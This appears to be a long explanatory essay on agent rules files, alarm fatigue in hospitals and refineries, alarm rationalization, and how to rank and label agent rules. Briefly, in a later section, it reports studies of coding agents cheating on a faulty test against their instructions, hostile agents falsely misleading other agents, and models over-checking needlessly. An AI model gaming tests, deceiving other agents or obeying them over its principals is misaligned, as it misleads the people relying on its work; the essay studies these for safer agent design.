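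The zero at 80 rules also sounds worse than it is. A model that keeps 93 percent of its rules would write a perfect essay about 3 times in 1,000, so we should expect none in 160 essays. Whether that is good enough depends on the rules. How often the agent keeps every rule matters if a court rejects any filing with a formatting error, but for "ask before deleting production data", only the rate for that rule matters.

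### One rule among many in a rules file

Real agent instructions often contain fewer but longer rules than these tests. Those collected for *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. The best model at the time fully followed fewer than 30 percent of the instructions, according to Kutomanov's review. If all 12 constraints were equally hard and independent, a model with that score would follow each one about 90 percent of the time.

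McMillan's rules-file experiment, the most direct test of dilution in agents, found that the length of the file had a negligible effect on compliance with the one rule being tested. Researchers have rarely run this kind of test on people. Some practitioners advise keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, but McMillan notes that no controlled comparison had validated that advice.

This result and Eliav's are compatible. In the essay test, all 80 rules applied to the same few paragraphs, whereas most lines in a long rules file are irrelevant to the function the agent is writing. The number of rules that apply to one action may matter much more than the number in the file, although no experiment here varied the two separately. If so, an author should worry less about the file's total length than about a single step, such as the commit, that a dozen rules govern at once.

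*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) varied the number of rules given to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real bug report, and the agent's fix has to pass the project's tests. The pass rate stayed between 59 and 67 percent for files of 0 to 50 rules, with no downward trend. Adding rules therefore didn't noticeably hurt the work, but the tests check only whether the bug is gone, so they don't show whether the agent followed the rules.

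### What obedience costs

An agent can also follow its rules and perform worse. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a rules file. They compared agents with no rules file to agents with a file generated by the agent's own setup command. On the new tasks, they also tested agents with the developers' file.

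Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20 percent on SWE-bench and 23 percent on the new tasks, but did not significantly change the share of tasks solved. Files written by developers raised the cost by at most 19 percent on average. They also raised the success rate by 2.4 percent, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The agents did respond to the files, so ignoring them doesn't explain the lack of benefit. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched and read more files. With a generated file, GPT-5.2 used 22 percent more reasoning tokens on the SWE-bench tasks. Each instruction was reasonable, but together they made the task longer. This counts as over-compliance only if the extra work was useless. Gloaguen and colleagues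 measured only whether the task was solved, so their score may miss the value of an additional test run.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found savings instead. The researchers had Codex recreate 124 small code changes with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, median running time fell by 29 percent and median output by 17 percent, but median total token use, which includes everything the agent reads, hardly changed. They inspected 50 outputs to check that the agent had attempted the task, but didn't test whether the code was correct.

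The model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex with GPT-5.2, and Lulla and colleagues used the closely related gpt-5.2-codex. The tasks and rules files differed more. Lulla and colleagues allowed at most 100 changed lines per task and selected rules files that describe the project's structure and conventions. They suspect that this spares the agent some exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues tested that idea by counting the steps an agent took before it first touched a file changed in the real fix, and found that rules files didn't reduce the number. The savings may be real for small tasks, but their cause is unknown.

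Zhang and colleagues report that an agent passed 50.0 percent of 58 tasks without rules, and between 57 and 64 percent of the same tasks with each of seven kinds of rules file. Files drawn at random from the internet did as well as carefully chosen ones. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of rules makes the agent work more carefully.

I would not rely on that conclusion, because no single comparison was significant and it rests on all seven differences being in the same direction. All seven comparisons used the same baseline run, so one unlucky baseline would make every alternative look good. In the experiment on the number of rules, the agent passed 60.3 percent of the same tasks with no rules. Compared with that result, the agent passed two more of the 58 tasks with the best rules files, and at least three of the seven kinds did worse than no rules.

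Zhang and colleagues also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18. The pass rate fell by 20 points when they removed "do not refactor unrelated code", and rose by more than 5 points when they removed either "handle edge cases" or "follow code style". The increases would fit over-compliance, with the agent handling cases nobody asked about, but neither was significant on 35 tasks.

### Why rules files keep growing

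Manufacturers add warnings because courts punish omissions more readily than excess. Authors of rules files are in a similar position. When an agent makes a mistake, a new rule is an obvious response, and its benefit is easy to see. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, examined 160 rule updates in open-source projects and found that the project's files complied with the rule 49 percent of the time before the update and 72 percent afterwards. (Developers may have fixed the files themselves in the meantime, so the agent doesn't necessarily deserve the credit.)

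The cost to other rules is much harder to see. Suppose a new rule raises compliance with its own instruction by 23 points and lowers compliance with each of 39 older rules by a tenth of a point. No author would detect a drop that small in any one rule, and the total loss is only 3.9 points, so the addition looks like a good trade. But if one of the older rules protects the production database, the drop in compliance with that rule may matter more than the 23-point gain.

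In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 code repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Developers rarely removed instructions one by one. Two thirds of removals happened in rewrites, commits that deleted at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Files grew by 2.8 percent per commit before a rewrite and 4.8 percent after.

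Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule. To delete a rule safely, they need to know what it prevents, and testing is an unreliable way to find out. If two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one does no harm, so both look useless, but removing both brings the mistake back. A complete check would have to try every combination of rules, which for a file with 39 instructions means $2^{39}$ versions, or about 550 billion.

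If this explanation is right, developers should delete young rules more readily than old ones. If rules mainly became outdated, the opposite should happen. In the data, the chance of deletion fell with age, roughly halving every three commits. The same pattern could appear if developers deleted bad rules early and kept good ones. Chakrabarti fitted a model of that alternative and it described the data poorly, but the evidence from repositories remains correlational.

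Chakrabarti had a language model maintain a prompt over 51 rounds, giving it only vague complaints about broken requirements. When the model could not record the reason for each instruction, the prompt grew to about three times the necessary size. When it could record reasons in comments, which were hidden from the model carrying out the task, the prompt ended 1.4 percent above the necessary size. Both versions met only 44 percent of the hidden requirements, so the comments prevented clutter but did not help the maintaining model find the right rules.

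Only 0.9 percent of instructions in the repositories had a recorded reason. Reasons that help the next maintainer can be kept outside the agent's context, since including reasons there lowered Sonnet 5's compliance in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety rules from automated deletion, because a rule against a rare disaster can look useless for years.

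## Alarm fatigue: habituation and learned distrust

The cautions in a rules file compete with the text around them. An alarm can also lose its effect because of the alarms that came before it. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a hospital death reported in the news in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

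PSNet defines alarm fatigue (or alert fatigue, for messages on a screen) as busy workers becoming desensitised to safety alerts and then ignoring them or responding badly. At least two mechanisms can produce this result.

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. A commuter who hears "mind the gap" at every station soon stops noticing it, even though the warning is accurate every time. The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to an alarm because earlier alarms of its kind were false. Someone who hears a car alarm in the street doesn't call the police, because every car alarm they remember was false. They have inferred, probably correctly, that this one is false too, whereas the commuter has learned nothing about whether the announcement is true.

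The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Habituation should fade after a rest, or when the warning changes its look or sound. Neither makes the alarms more accurate, so distrust should persist until the alarms start to be right.

Hospital researchers often blur this distinction, and some add overload, meaning more alerts than a person has time to sort. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors used "alert fatigue" to describe not noticing alerts, dismissing them by rule of thumb, and finding that they took too much effort to interpret.

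### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. PSNet's figure of more than 2 million alerts in a month comes from this study. Most of the alarms were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

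Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds that can indicate a dangerous heart rhythm. They judged 88.8 percent of them false, but the rate varied widely by kind. It was 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, and 97 percent for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm. One patient with a weak electrical signal accounted for 45 percent of the alarms they checked, so the overall rate may not hold for a typical patient.

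Many true alarms also required no action. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those from one patient whose implant ended every episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Some of the excess alarms came from settings nobody had adjusted. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute while the alarm limit stayed at the hospital's default of 130, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

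These nurses had ample opportunity to habituate to the alarms and to learn to distrust them. But Drew and colleagues counted the alarms and not the nurses' responses, so we can't tell from their data whether either happened.

### Workload, repetition and new reminders

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured responses using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. When a clinician opened a patient's file, the software showed reminders, for instance that the patient was due a vaccine. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19 percent of them.

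If clinicians ignore reminders because they are overloaded, those with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative reminders should accept fewer. If they ignore them because they have become desensitised, they should accept a new reminder most often in its first months and less often after that.

Workload, measured in patients or visits, made no difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who got two more per visit would accept them about half as often ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

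Only six new reminders had enough data to test desensitisation. One of them, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, peaked early and then declined, but patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere.

Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a sign of uninformative reminders, although the effect of repeats looks like habituation. Clinicians rejected later copies of a reminder for the same patient 88 percent of the time if they had rejected the first, compared with 52 percent if they had accepted it. A patient who refused a vaccine in March will probably refuse it again in June, so this difference could arise without any fatigue.

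The study compared clinicians with one another, without random assignment. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders almost twice as often, a result that fits no theory of alarm fatigue. Some unmeasured difference between clinicians or their patients probably explains this and may affect the other results too. The case against desensitisation is also weak. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to a new alert prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Clinicians who already saw thousands of reminders a year may also have habituated to the format long before the six new ones appeared.

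### Security warnings in a brain scanner

In a laboratory, researchers can repeat a warning without making it true or false. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning, and kept falling after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, extended this to a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day. Half always looked the same, and the other half changed each time, with a red background, a symbol or an animation. The researchers also showed new images of ordinary software each day as a baseline, to separate habituation from tiredness.

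Brain responses and eye movements declined with repetition, within each day and across the week, and recovered only partly overnight. The changing warnings held attention better. Learned distrust can't easily explain the decline, because participants only rated how severe each warning looked, and no warning turned out to be right or wrong.

A second experiment measured behaviour over three weeks, as 102 students downloaded apps to their own phones from a store the researchers had built. Each download triggered a warning that listed the app's permissions, and the researchers told the students to reject any app with one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos. The share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87 to 55 percent when the warnings always looked the same, and from 87 to 76 percent when their appearance changed.

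Of the 7,248 warnings, 4,553 listed only harmless permissions, so these students could also have learned that most warnings don't indicate a risk. But both groups got the same random mix of risky and harmless warnings, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point decline in the group with changing warnings could come from either habituation or learned distrust.

Habituation can also spread to warnings people have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that people who had habituated to ordinary notifications also responded less to a new security warning that resembled them. According to the paper, this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart, but a distinct look or a different way of responding reduces the effect.

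### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. Suppose a leak detector in a warehouse sounds for 95 percent of leaks and for 5 percent of checks without a leak, and that there is a leak at 1 percent of checks. In signal detection terms its $d'$ is about 3.3, well above the 2 of the radiologists Ana and Ben. In 10,000 checks there are 100 leaks, which cause 95 alarms, and 9,900 checks without a leak, which cause 495. The probability that an alarm is true is

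$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 0.16$$

A detector that caught every leak would raise this only to 17 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

Whether a guard should respond depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is true, $L$ the loss that checking would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of checking. Ignoring the alarm is optimal when

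$$pL < C$$

At $p = 0.16$, a check is worthwhile if the loss from an unnoticed leak is more than about six times the burden of checking. If checking takes the guard ten minutes, the guard shouldn't go when an unnoticed leak would mean half an hour of mopping, but should go every time when a leak would ruin the stock.

A person who follows the rule responds the same way every time to the same kind of alarm at the same stakes. People may instead match their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching. Ancker and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation of their results. Probability matching can be almost as bad as ignoring every alarm. If each check is a loss of 1 unit, each missed leak is a loss of 100, and 16 of 100 alarms are real, a guard who always checks loses 100 units, one who never checks loses 1,600, and one who checks a random 16 alarms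 loses about 1,360.

In intensive care, 12 of 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms, or about 1 in 320, were true and lasted long enough to treat. Although the rule seems to require a response to every alarm, because a possible death outweighs 320 trips to a bedside, checks take more time from other patients as the number of alarms rises. If a nurse spent two minutes on each of 187 alarms a day at a single bed, the checks would take more than six hours.

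The rule also works only if $p$ is right for the type of alarm. A nurse who has learned that nine alarms in ten are false would trust ventricular fibrillation alarms far too little, since two in three of those are true. PSNet describes the central danger of alert fatigue as clinicians ignoring critical alerts along with meaningless ones. Ranking alerts by severity is one way to separate the two.

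### Settings where the effect is weak

False alarms don't always make people stop responding. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) summarises two studies of tornado warnings in the United States. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the Southeast and found that fears of a cry-wolf effect may be exaggerated. Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict how many false alarms people thought they'd had, but did predict how they responded. This second finding is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which people notice false alarms, keep count and lose trust.

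The cost rule may help explain why people would keep responding to tornado warnings. A tornado can kill, and going to the basement takes a few minutes, so even someone who expects a false alarm has good reason to go.

Evidence that more alarms cause more fatigue is also weaker than hospital guidance implies. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and nurses who have stopped noticing alarms may be poor judges of their own fatigue.

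### Could an agent get used to a warning?

Last month's false alarms can still affect how a nurse responds to new alarms, but they don't carry over to an agent in the same way, because a model's weights normally stay fixed during use and a new session contains nothing from earlier ones unless the harness has stored it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that the influence of earlier events on agents' behavior can shrink greatly between contexts. Coding agents worked on problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some first saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of these agents cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding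 figures were 39 and 32 percent. The experiment tested a bad example rather than a false alarm, but learned distrust of an alarm might fade in the same way.

Notes could also preserve distrust. If an agent writes "the disk alert is always a false positive" in a file that later sessions load, each session starts with that conclusion but without the evidence for it. A model trained on many coding sessions full of harmless warnings might also learn to ignore warnings in general, and it would have that habit from the start of every session.

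If a model habituated within a single context, the twentieth copy of a warning would have less effect than the first simply because nineteen copies precede it. The attention calculation doesn't guarantee this, because it draws information from every copy, and repetition could just as well strengthen the message.

In two experiments, repetition strengthened the effect of messages on AI agents. Vaid had honest agents post warnings in a team chat that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning 12 did, and after two warnings only 2. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a scheduling task in which hostile agents repeatedly and falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had believed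 the claim and asked the agent again. With the whole conversation in context, 58 percent of answers were false. Deleting the single most important message reduced that to 50 percent, while deleting the repeated claims reduced it to 2 percent. However, all these messages bore directly on the agents' decisions, so neither experiment shows how an agent treats the fiftieth alert that requires no action.

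Learned distrust is easier to imagine in an agent, because it needs only a record of past alarms in the context and the ability to draw a conclusion from it. Models have that ability. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most of the models tested identified the most reliable of four peers from the peers' past answers more than 90 percent of the time on one set of questions.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether models act sensibly on such evidence. Seven models decided whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check the partner's work or pay for a safeguard, with all costs stated. When the evidence about the partner changed, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed or kept their choices as the evidence required in all 36 pairs of histories. However, most models checked too much. In 32 scenarios where no check was worth its cost,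 Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced the expected loss by 0.046. By the cost rule, these models heeded too many alarms. But each scenario lasted only three decisions, and alarm fatigue in people builds up over far more.

If an agent came to distrust a monitor, it might dismiss true alerts along with false ones. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) studied models playing Werewolf, a party game in which players accuse each other of secretly being wolves. Larger models were better at resisting accusations from wolves they distrusted. When models trusted the accuser, true and false accusations changed their beliefs by similar amounts, which suggests they relied heavily on the source.

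Distrust also requires feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance on a chatbot's advice to its actual reliability when the experimenters told them the correct answers. An agent gets this kind of feedback by checking alerts rather than dismissing them. If the alerts are false, the proof accumulates in its context, so an agent that checks every alert has more reason to stop checking than one that dismisses them.

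A short literature search found no study that directly tested either mechanism by giving an agent a run of false alerts and then a real one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines a measure for people, the habituation effect, that such a test could adapt. It compares decision-makers who have received an algorithm's advice on every case so far with others who receive it for the first time on the current case. Even in research on people, only 51 of the 274 trials the paper reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

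To separate habituation from learned distrust in agents, an experimenter could write three equally long versions of a session, each ending with the same true alert about a production database. The first version has no earlier alerts. The second has nineteen, with no sign of whether they were true. The third has the same nineteen, but a query after each one shows that it concerned a test copy of the database. If agents respond to the final alert less often in the second version than in the first, that suggests habituation, and a further drop in the third suggests learned distrust.

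Until someone runs such a test, an author can still decide what to write by comparing the effort of checking an alert with the expected loss from ignoring it. Checking which database an alert concerns usually takes an agent one read-only query, while a lost production table may be unrecoverable. The query is worth running even if only one alert in a thousand is true, so the specification can require it for every alert, however many earlier ones were false. The comparison changes if the agent has to ask a person each time, because each check then takes someone's attention, and that person can develop alarm fatigue and start approving requests without reading them.

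## Ranking alarms and ranking rules

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several processing units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, part of the plant exploded. The UK Health and Safety Executive's accident summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, traces the explosion to a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling a vessel with flammable liquid that couldn't drain. The liquid escaped through the pressure-relief pipes into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons came out and caught fire 110 metres away.

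Staff faced a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. The accident summary lists the excess of alarms as one of several failures, along with poor maintenance, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) reports that the operators abandoned the alarm system during the upset because it was more of a hindrance than a help.

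IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm flood as a rate of alarms beyond what the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. A flood can overwhelm even an operator who hasn't become habituated to alarms or learned to distrust them. Even if every alarm is accurate and new, the operator can't tell which one to deal with first.

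### How a plant reviews its alarms

Until the 1970s, every alarm took up control panel space and engineering time, so someone had to justify it. Kemble (2021), in *Alarm Management – A Practical Guide*, points out that software has made alarms practically free, and engineers now configure many more of them. Alarm rationalization restores the need for justification by reviewing every alarm in a system to decide whether it should exist, what response it requires and how urgent it is.

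Two documents describe the procedure. EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), is a guide from a British association of equipment users and contains no mandatory requirements. ISA-18.2 is an American standard that regulators and insurers treat as good engineering practice. Under either, a plant first writes an alarm philosophy, which sets out how it will judge and rank alarms. A team then reviews the alarms one by one.

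When the team reviews an alarm that sounds when a fuel tank is 90 percent full, it asks whether this condition is abnormal, whether the operator has to act to prevent a definite consequence, and whether another alarm already indicates the same thing. A signal that fails this screening may still be useful. EEMUA's guide has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, so a finished batch doesn't have to trigger an alarm.

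If the alarm passes, the team records its cause, its consequence, the operator's response and the time available. For the tank, these might be a stuck inlet valve, a fuel spill, closing a second valve by hand, and 15 minutes. The time depends on the alarm's setting. If the tank holds 500 cubic metres and fills at 200 cubic metres an hour, an alarm set at 90 percent leaves 15 minutes before the tank is full. Raising the setting to 95 percent would leave 7.5 minutes, which is not enough if the operator needs ten.

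The record also helps whoever reviews the alarm years later. Siemens notes that many plant teams are afraid to remove an old alarm because they assume someone had a reason for it. Chakrabarti gives much the same explanation for the growth of rules files.

An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon it will happen. A spill 15 minutes away outranks an equally bad one two hours away. The team then looks for alarms that give operators no new information in certain plant states. For example, flow drops when a pump trips, so the software can hide the low-flow alarm. Operators can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a set time and then brings it back so that nobody forgets it.

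After that, the plant keeps counting alarms and auditing the system. Reviewers often start with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat constantly and unnecessarily. Before they change anything, they can take the past month's alarms and work out what operators would have received under the new settings. IChemE Safety Centre suggests these targets for each operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
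|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

The target average is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the process recover. About 80 percent of alarms should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. At the target rate, an operator gets six alarms an hour, or 72 in a 12-hour shift, of which three or four are high priority. A nurse looking after two of the intensive-care beds that Drew and colleagues monitored would hear about 16 an hour, which is in the poor range.

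These numbers are conventions for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. Companies also find them hard to meet. In a university thesis on company alarm data, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share. If more than a quarter of all alarms are high-priority, the label doesn't help an operator choose between them.

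The evidence that rationalization reduces alarms is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. Siemens cites a study in which short delays before an alarm sounds or clears, along with other changes to settings, cut the number of alarms by 45 to 90 percent. Kemble describes a gas plant in Egypt where alarms fell from 400 to 8 per ten minutes and shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. But Kemble's employer, ABB, did that work and sells the service, and without a comparison plant we can't tell how much of the drop in shutdowns was due to the review.

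### Ranked alerts in hospitals

Hospitals provide a more direct test of ranking. Prescribing software warns doctors when they order two drugs that interact badly. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two academic hospitals that used the same database of interactions, but only one ranked its alerts by severity. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that clinicians accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts at the hospital with ranked alerts, against 34 percent at the other.

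But the hospitals differed in more than ranking. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the most severe alerts at the first hospital were hard stops, which kept the doctor from continuing with the order. That alone would produce a 100 percent acceptance rate, whatever doctors thought of the alerts. According to the same column, ranking also improved compliance in general, and hard stops could explain very little of that improvement because they made up only 0.2 percent of the alerts. Still, a comparison of two hospitals can't rule out other differences between their doctors or patients.

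Ranking also fails if the top rank is full of false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examines 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed, so most of those overrides were probably sound. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused about half of the alerts. A refinery engineer would call this combination a "bad actor" and fix it first.

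Hospitals have no agreed equivalent of the refineries' three priorities. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* finds no consensus on how many severity levels there should be. PSNet recommends that only severe alerts interrupt the clinician. It also reports that software developers hesitate to remove alerts because they could be liable if a patient were harmed without a warning. Manufacturers add lines to product labels for the same reason.

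### Reviewing twelve rules

A team can try the same procedure on an agent specification. Suppose its agent maintains an online shop's website. The shop keeps its orders in a database called `shop_live` and its old invoices in `billing_archive`, and neither has a backup. Over two years, the team has collected twelve rules for the agent.

| | Rule as written | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask before deleting production data | Keep at top priority and name the databases | Deleted rows are unrecoverable |
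| 2 | Be extremely careful with the live database | Merge into 1 | It calls for no action of its own |
| 3 | Never delete old invoices without permission | Merge into 1 | Rule 1 covers `billing_archive` |
| 4 | Never push to the main branch | Enforce by software | The code server can refuse the push |
| 5 | Never commit passwords or keys | Enforce by software and keep at medium priority | A scanner misses unusual formats |
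| 6 | Never email customers without approval | Enforce by software | The email tool can be limited to saving drafts |
| 7 | Indent code with four spaces | Enforce by software | A formatting program can do it |
| 8 | Write clean code | Delete | It names no specific action |
| 9 | Do not use the old tax module | Delete | The team removed the module last year |
| 10 | Run the tests before you finish | Keep at medium priority | Faulty code can reach customers, but the team can repair it |
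| 11 | Close every ticket the same day | Keep at low priority, below 1 | The agent may have to wait overnight for permission |
| 12 | Use the formal "u" in Dutch texts | Keep at low priority and load only with the Dutch files | It is irrelevant to other work |

Rules 1, 5, 10 and 11 stay in the file that the harness loads at the start of every session. The team also keeps a record of each rule outside the agent's context. In the record for rule 1, the cause is a command that deletes or overwrites rows in either database, the consequence is permanent loss, and the response is to show the user the command and wait.

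An operator gets an alarm while there is still time to act, but an agent can finish a harmful command within a second. For an agent's rules, the nearest equivalent to the operator's response time is how long the team has to undo the action afterwards. The team can still revert a bad commit a week later, but not the deletion of invoices, which are gone at once. Rule 1 therefore outranks rule 10, even though the agent will probably skip the tests more often than it deletes invoices.

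The priority shares are harder to apply to an agent's rules, since 5 percent of twelve rules is less than one rule. The shares also describe the alarms that sound in a refinery, rather than all the alarms that exist. The equivalent for an agent would be how often each rule applies. Rule 1 might apply in one session out of fifty, so it would still be rare even though it takes up a quarter of the shortened list.

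Given McMillan's results on file length, the shorter list may not do much on its own to make the agent follow rule 1. The review is more likely to help by moving some rules into software, naming the databases, and exposing the conflict between rules 1 and 11. An agent that has to close a ticket today but can't get permission until tomorrow will break one of those two rules, no matter how short the list is.

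### Saying which rule wins

Developers often rely on message roles to settle conflicts between instructions, expecting a system message to override a user message. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *Control Illusion*, giving six models pairs of formatting rules that no answer could satisfy together, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They combined six such pairs with 100 writing tasks and gave each rule priority in turn, for 1,200 test cases.

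When the system message contained the priority rule and the user message contained a conflicting rule, the models followed only the priority rule in 7 to 47 percent of answers. When given the rules separately, they followed them 80 to 91 percent of the time. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised the average rate of following only the priority rule from about 24 to 33 percent.

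The researchers then stated the priority explicitly, with instructions such as "Follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2 when they conflict". They put this guidance in either the system message or the user message, with or without labels such as "Constraint 1:" before the rules. The table shows the share of answers that obeyed only the priority rule, averaged over the six models.

| Where the guidance was | Rules without labels | Rules with labels |
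|---|---|---|
| System message | 32% | 62% |
| User message | 35% | 70% |

Labels added 30 points or more in both positions, while moving the guidance made a difference of 3 to 8 points, in favour of the user message. Labels may work mainly because they make the guidance intelligible. Without them, the model has to guess which rule is Constraint 1. So the result supports giving rules names that other rules can refer to, but it isn't evidence that marking one rule as important has the same effect. For the shop, the labels could look like this:

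> DATA: Ask the user before any command that deletes or overwrites rows in `shop_live` or `billing_archive`.
>
> TICKETS: Close every ticket on the day it arrives.
>
> If DATA and TICKETS conflict, follow DATA and leave the ticket open.

All six models were also biased toward lowercase over capitals and toward longer answers over ones of fewer than five sentences, even when neither rule had priority. Their answers rarely mentioned that the rules clashed. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20 percent of its answers. An author who waits for the agent to report a conflict may therefore never learn of it, and has to look for conflicts during the review.

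All six models date from 2024, and the rules concerned formatting in single answers. Later models seem to cope better. Anthropic reports that Claude can generally work out what the user wants when instructions clash, although it has to think more carefully first. In McMillan's experiment, a contradictory second file had no detectable effect on compliance. But neither finding comes from a test where the agent had to put a safety rule above another instruction.

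### Explicit rules or judgment

Another way to avoid conflicts is to write fewer rules and let the model decide, as Anthropic did when it cut most of Claude Code's system prompt. It replaced a near-ban on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom". It also moved instructions for reviewing and verifying code into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them, much as a plant hides alarms that don't apply to its current state.

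According to Anthropic, strong guidance was once necessary to avoid worst cases such as deleted files, and newer models can do without much of it. But the coding evaluations behind that conclusion didn't measure safety, and the removed rules that Anthropic quotes are about comments and planning documents. In the same account, Anthropic advises authors not to overconstrain the agent "except in highly important areas", which allows a rule like DATA.

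The case for relying on a model's judgment is strongest when situations vary and mistakes do little harm. For example, no specification author can list every function that deserves a long comment, and a wrong choice wastes a minute of a reviewer's time. A fixed rule will be wrong for some functions, and a model that follows it there will do worse than one that reads the code and decides.

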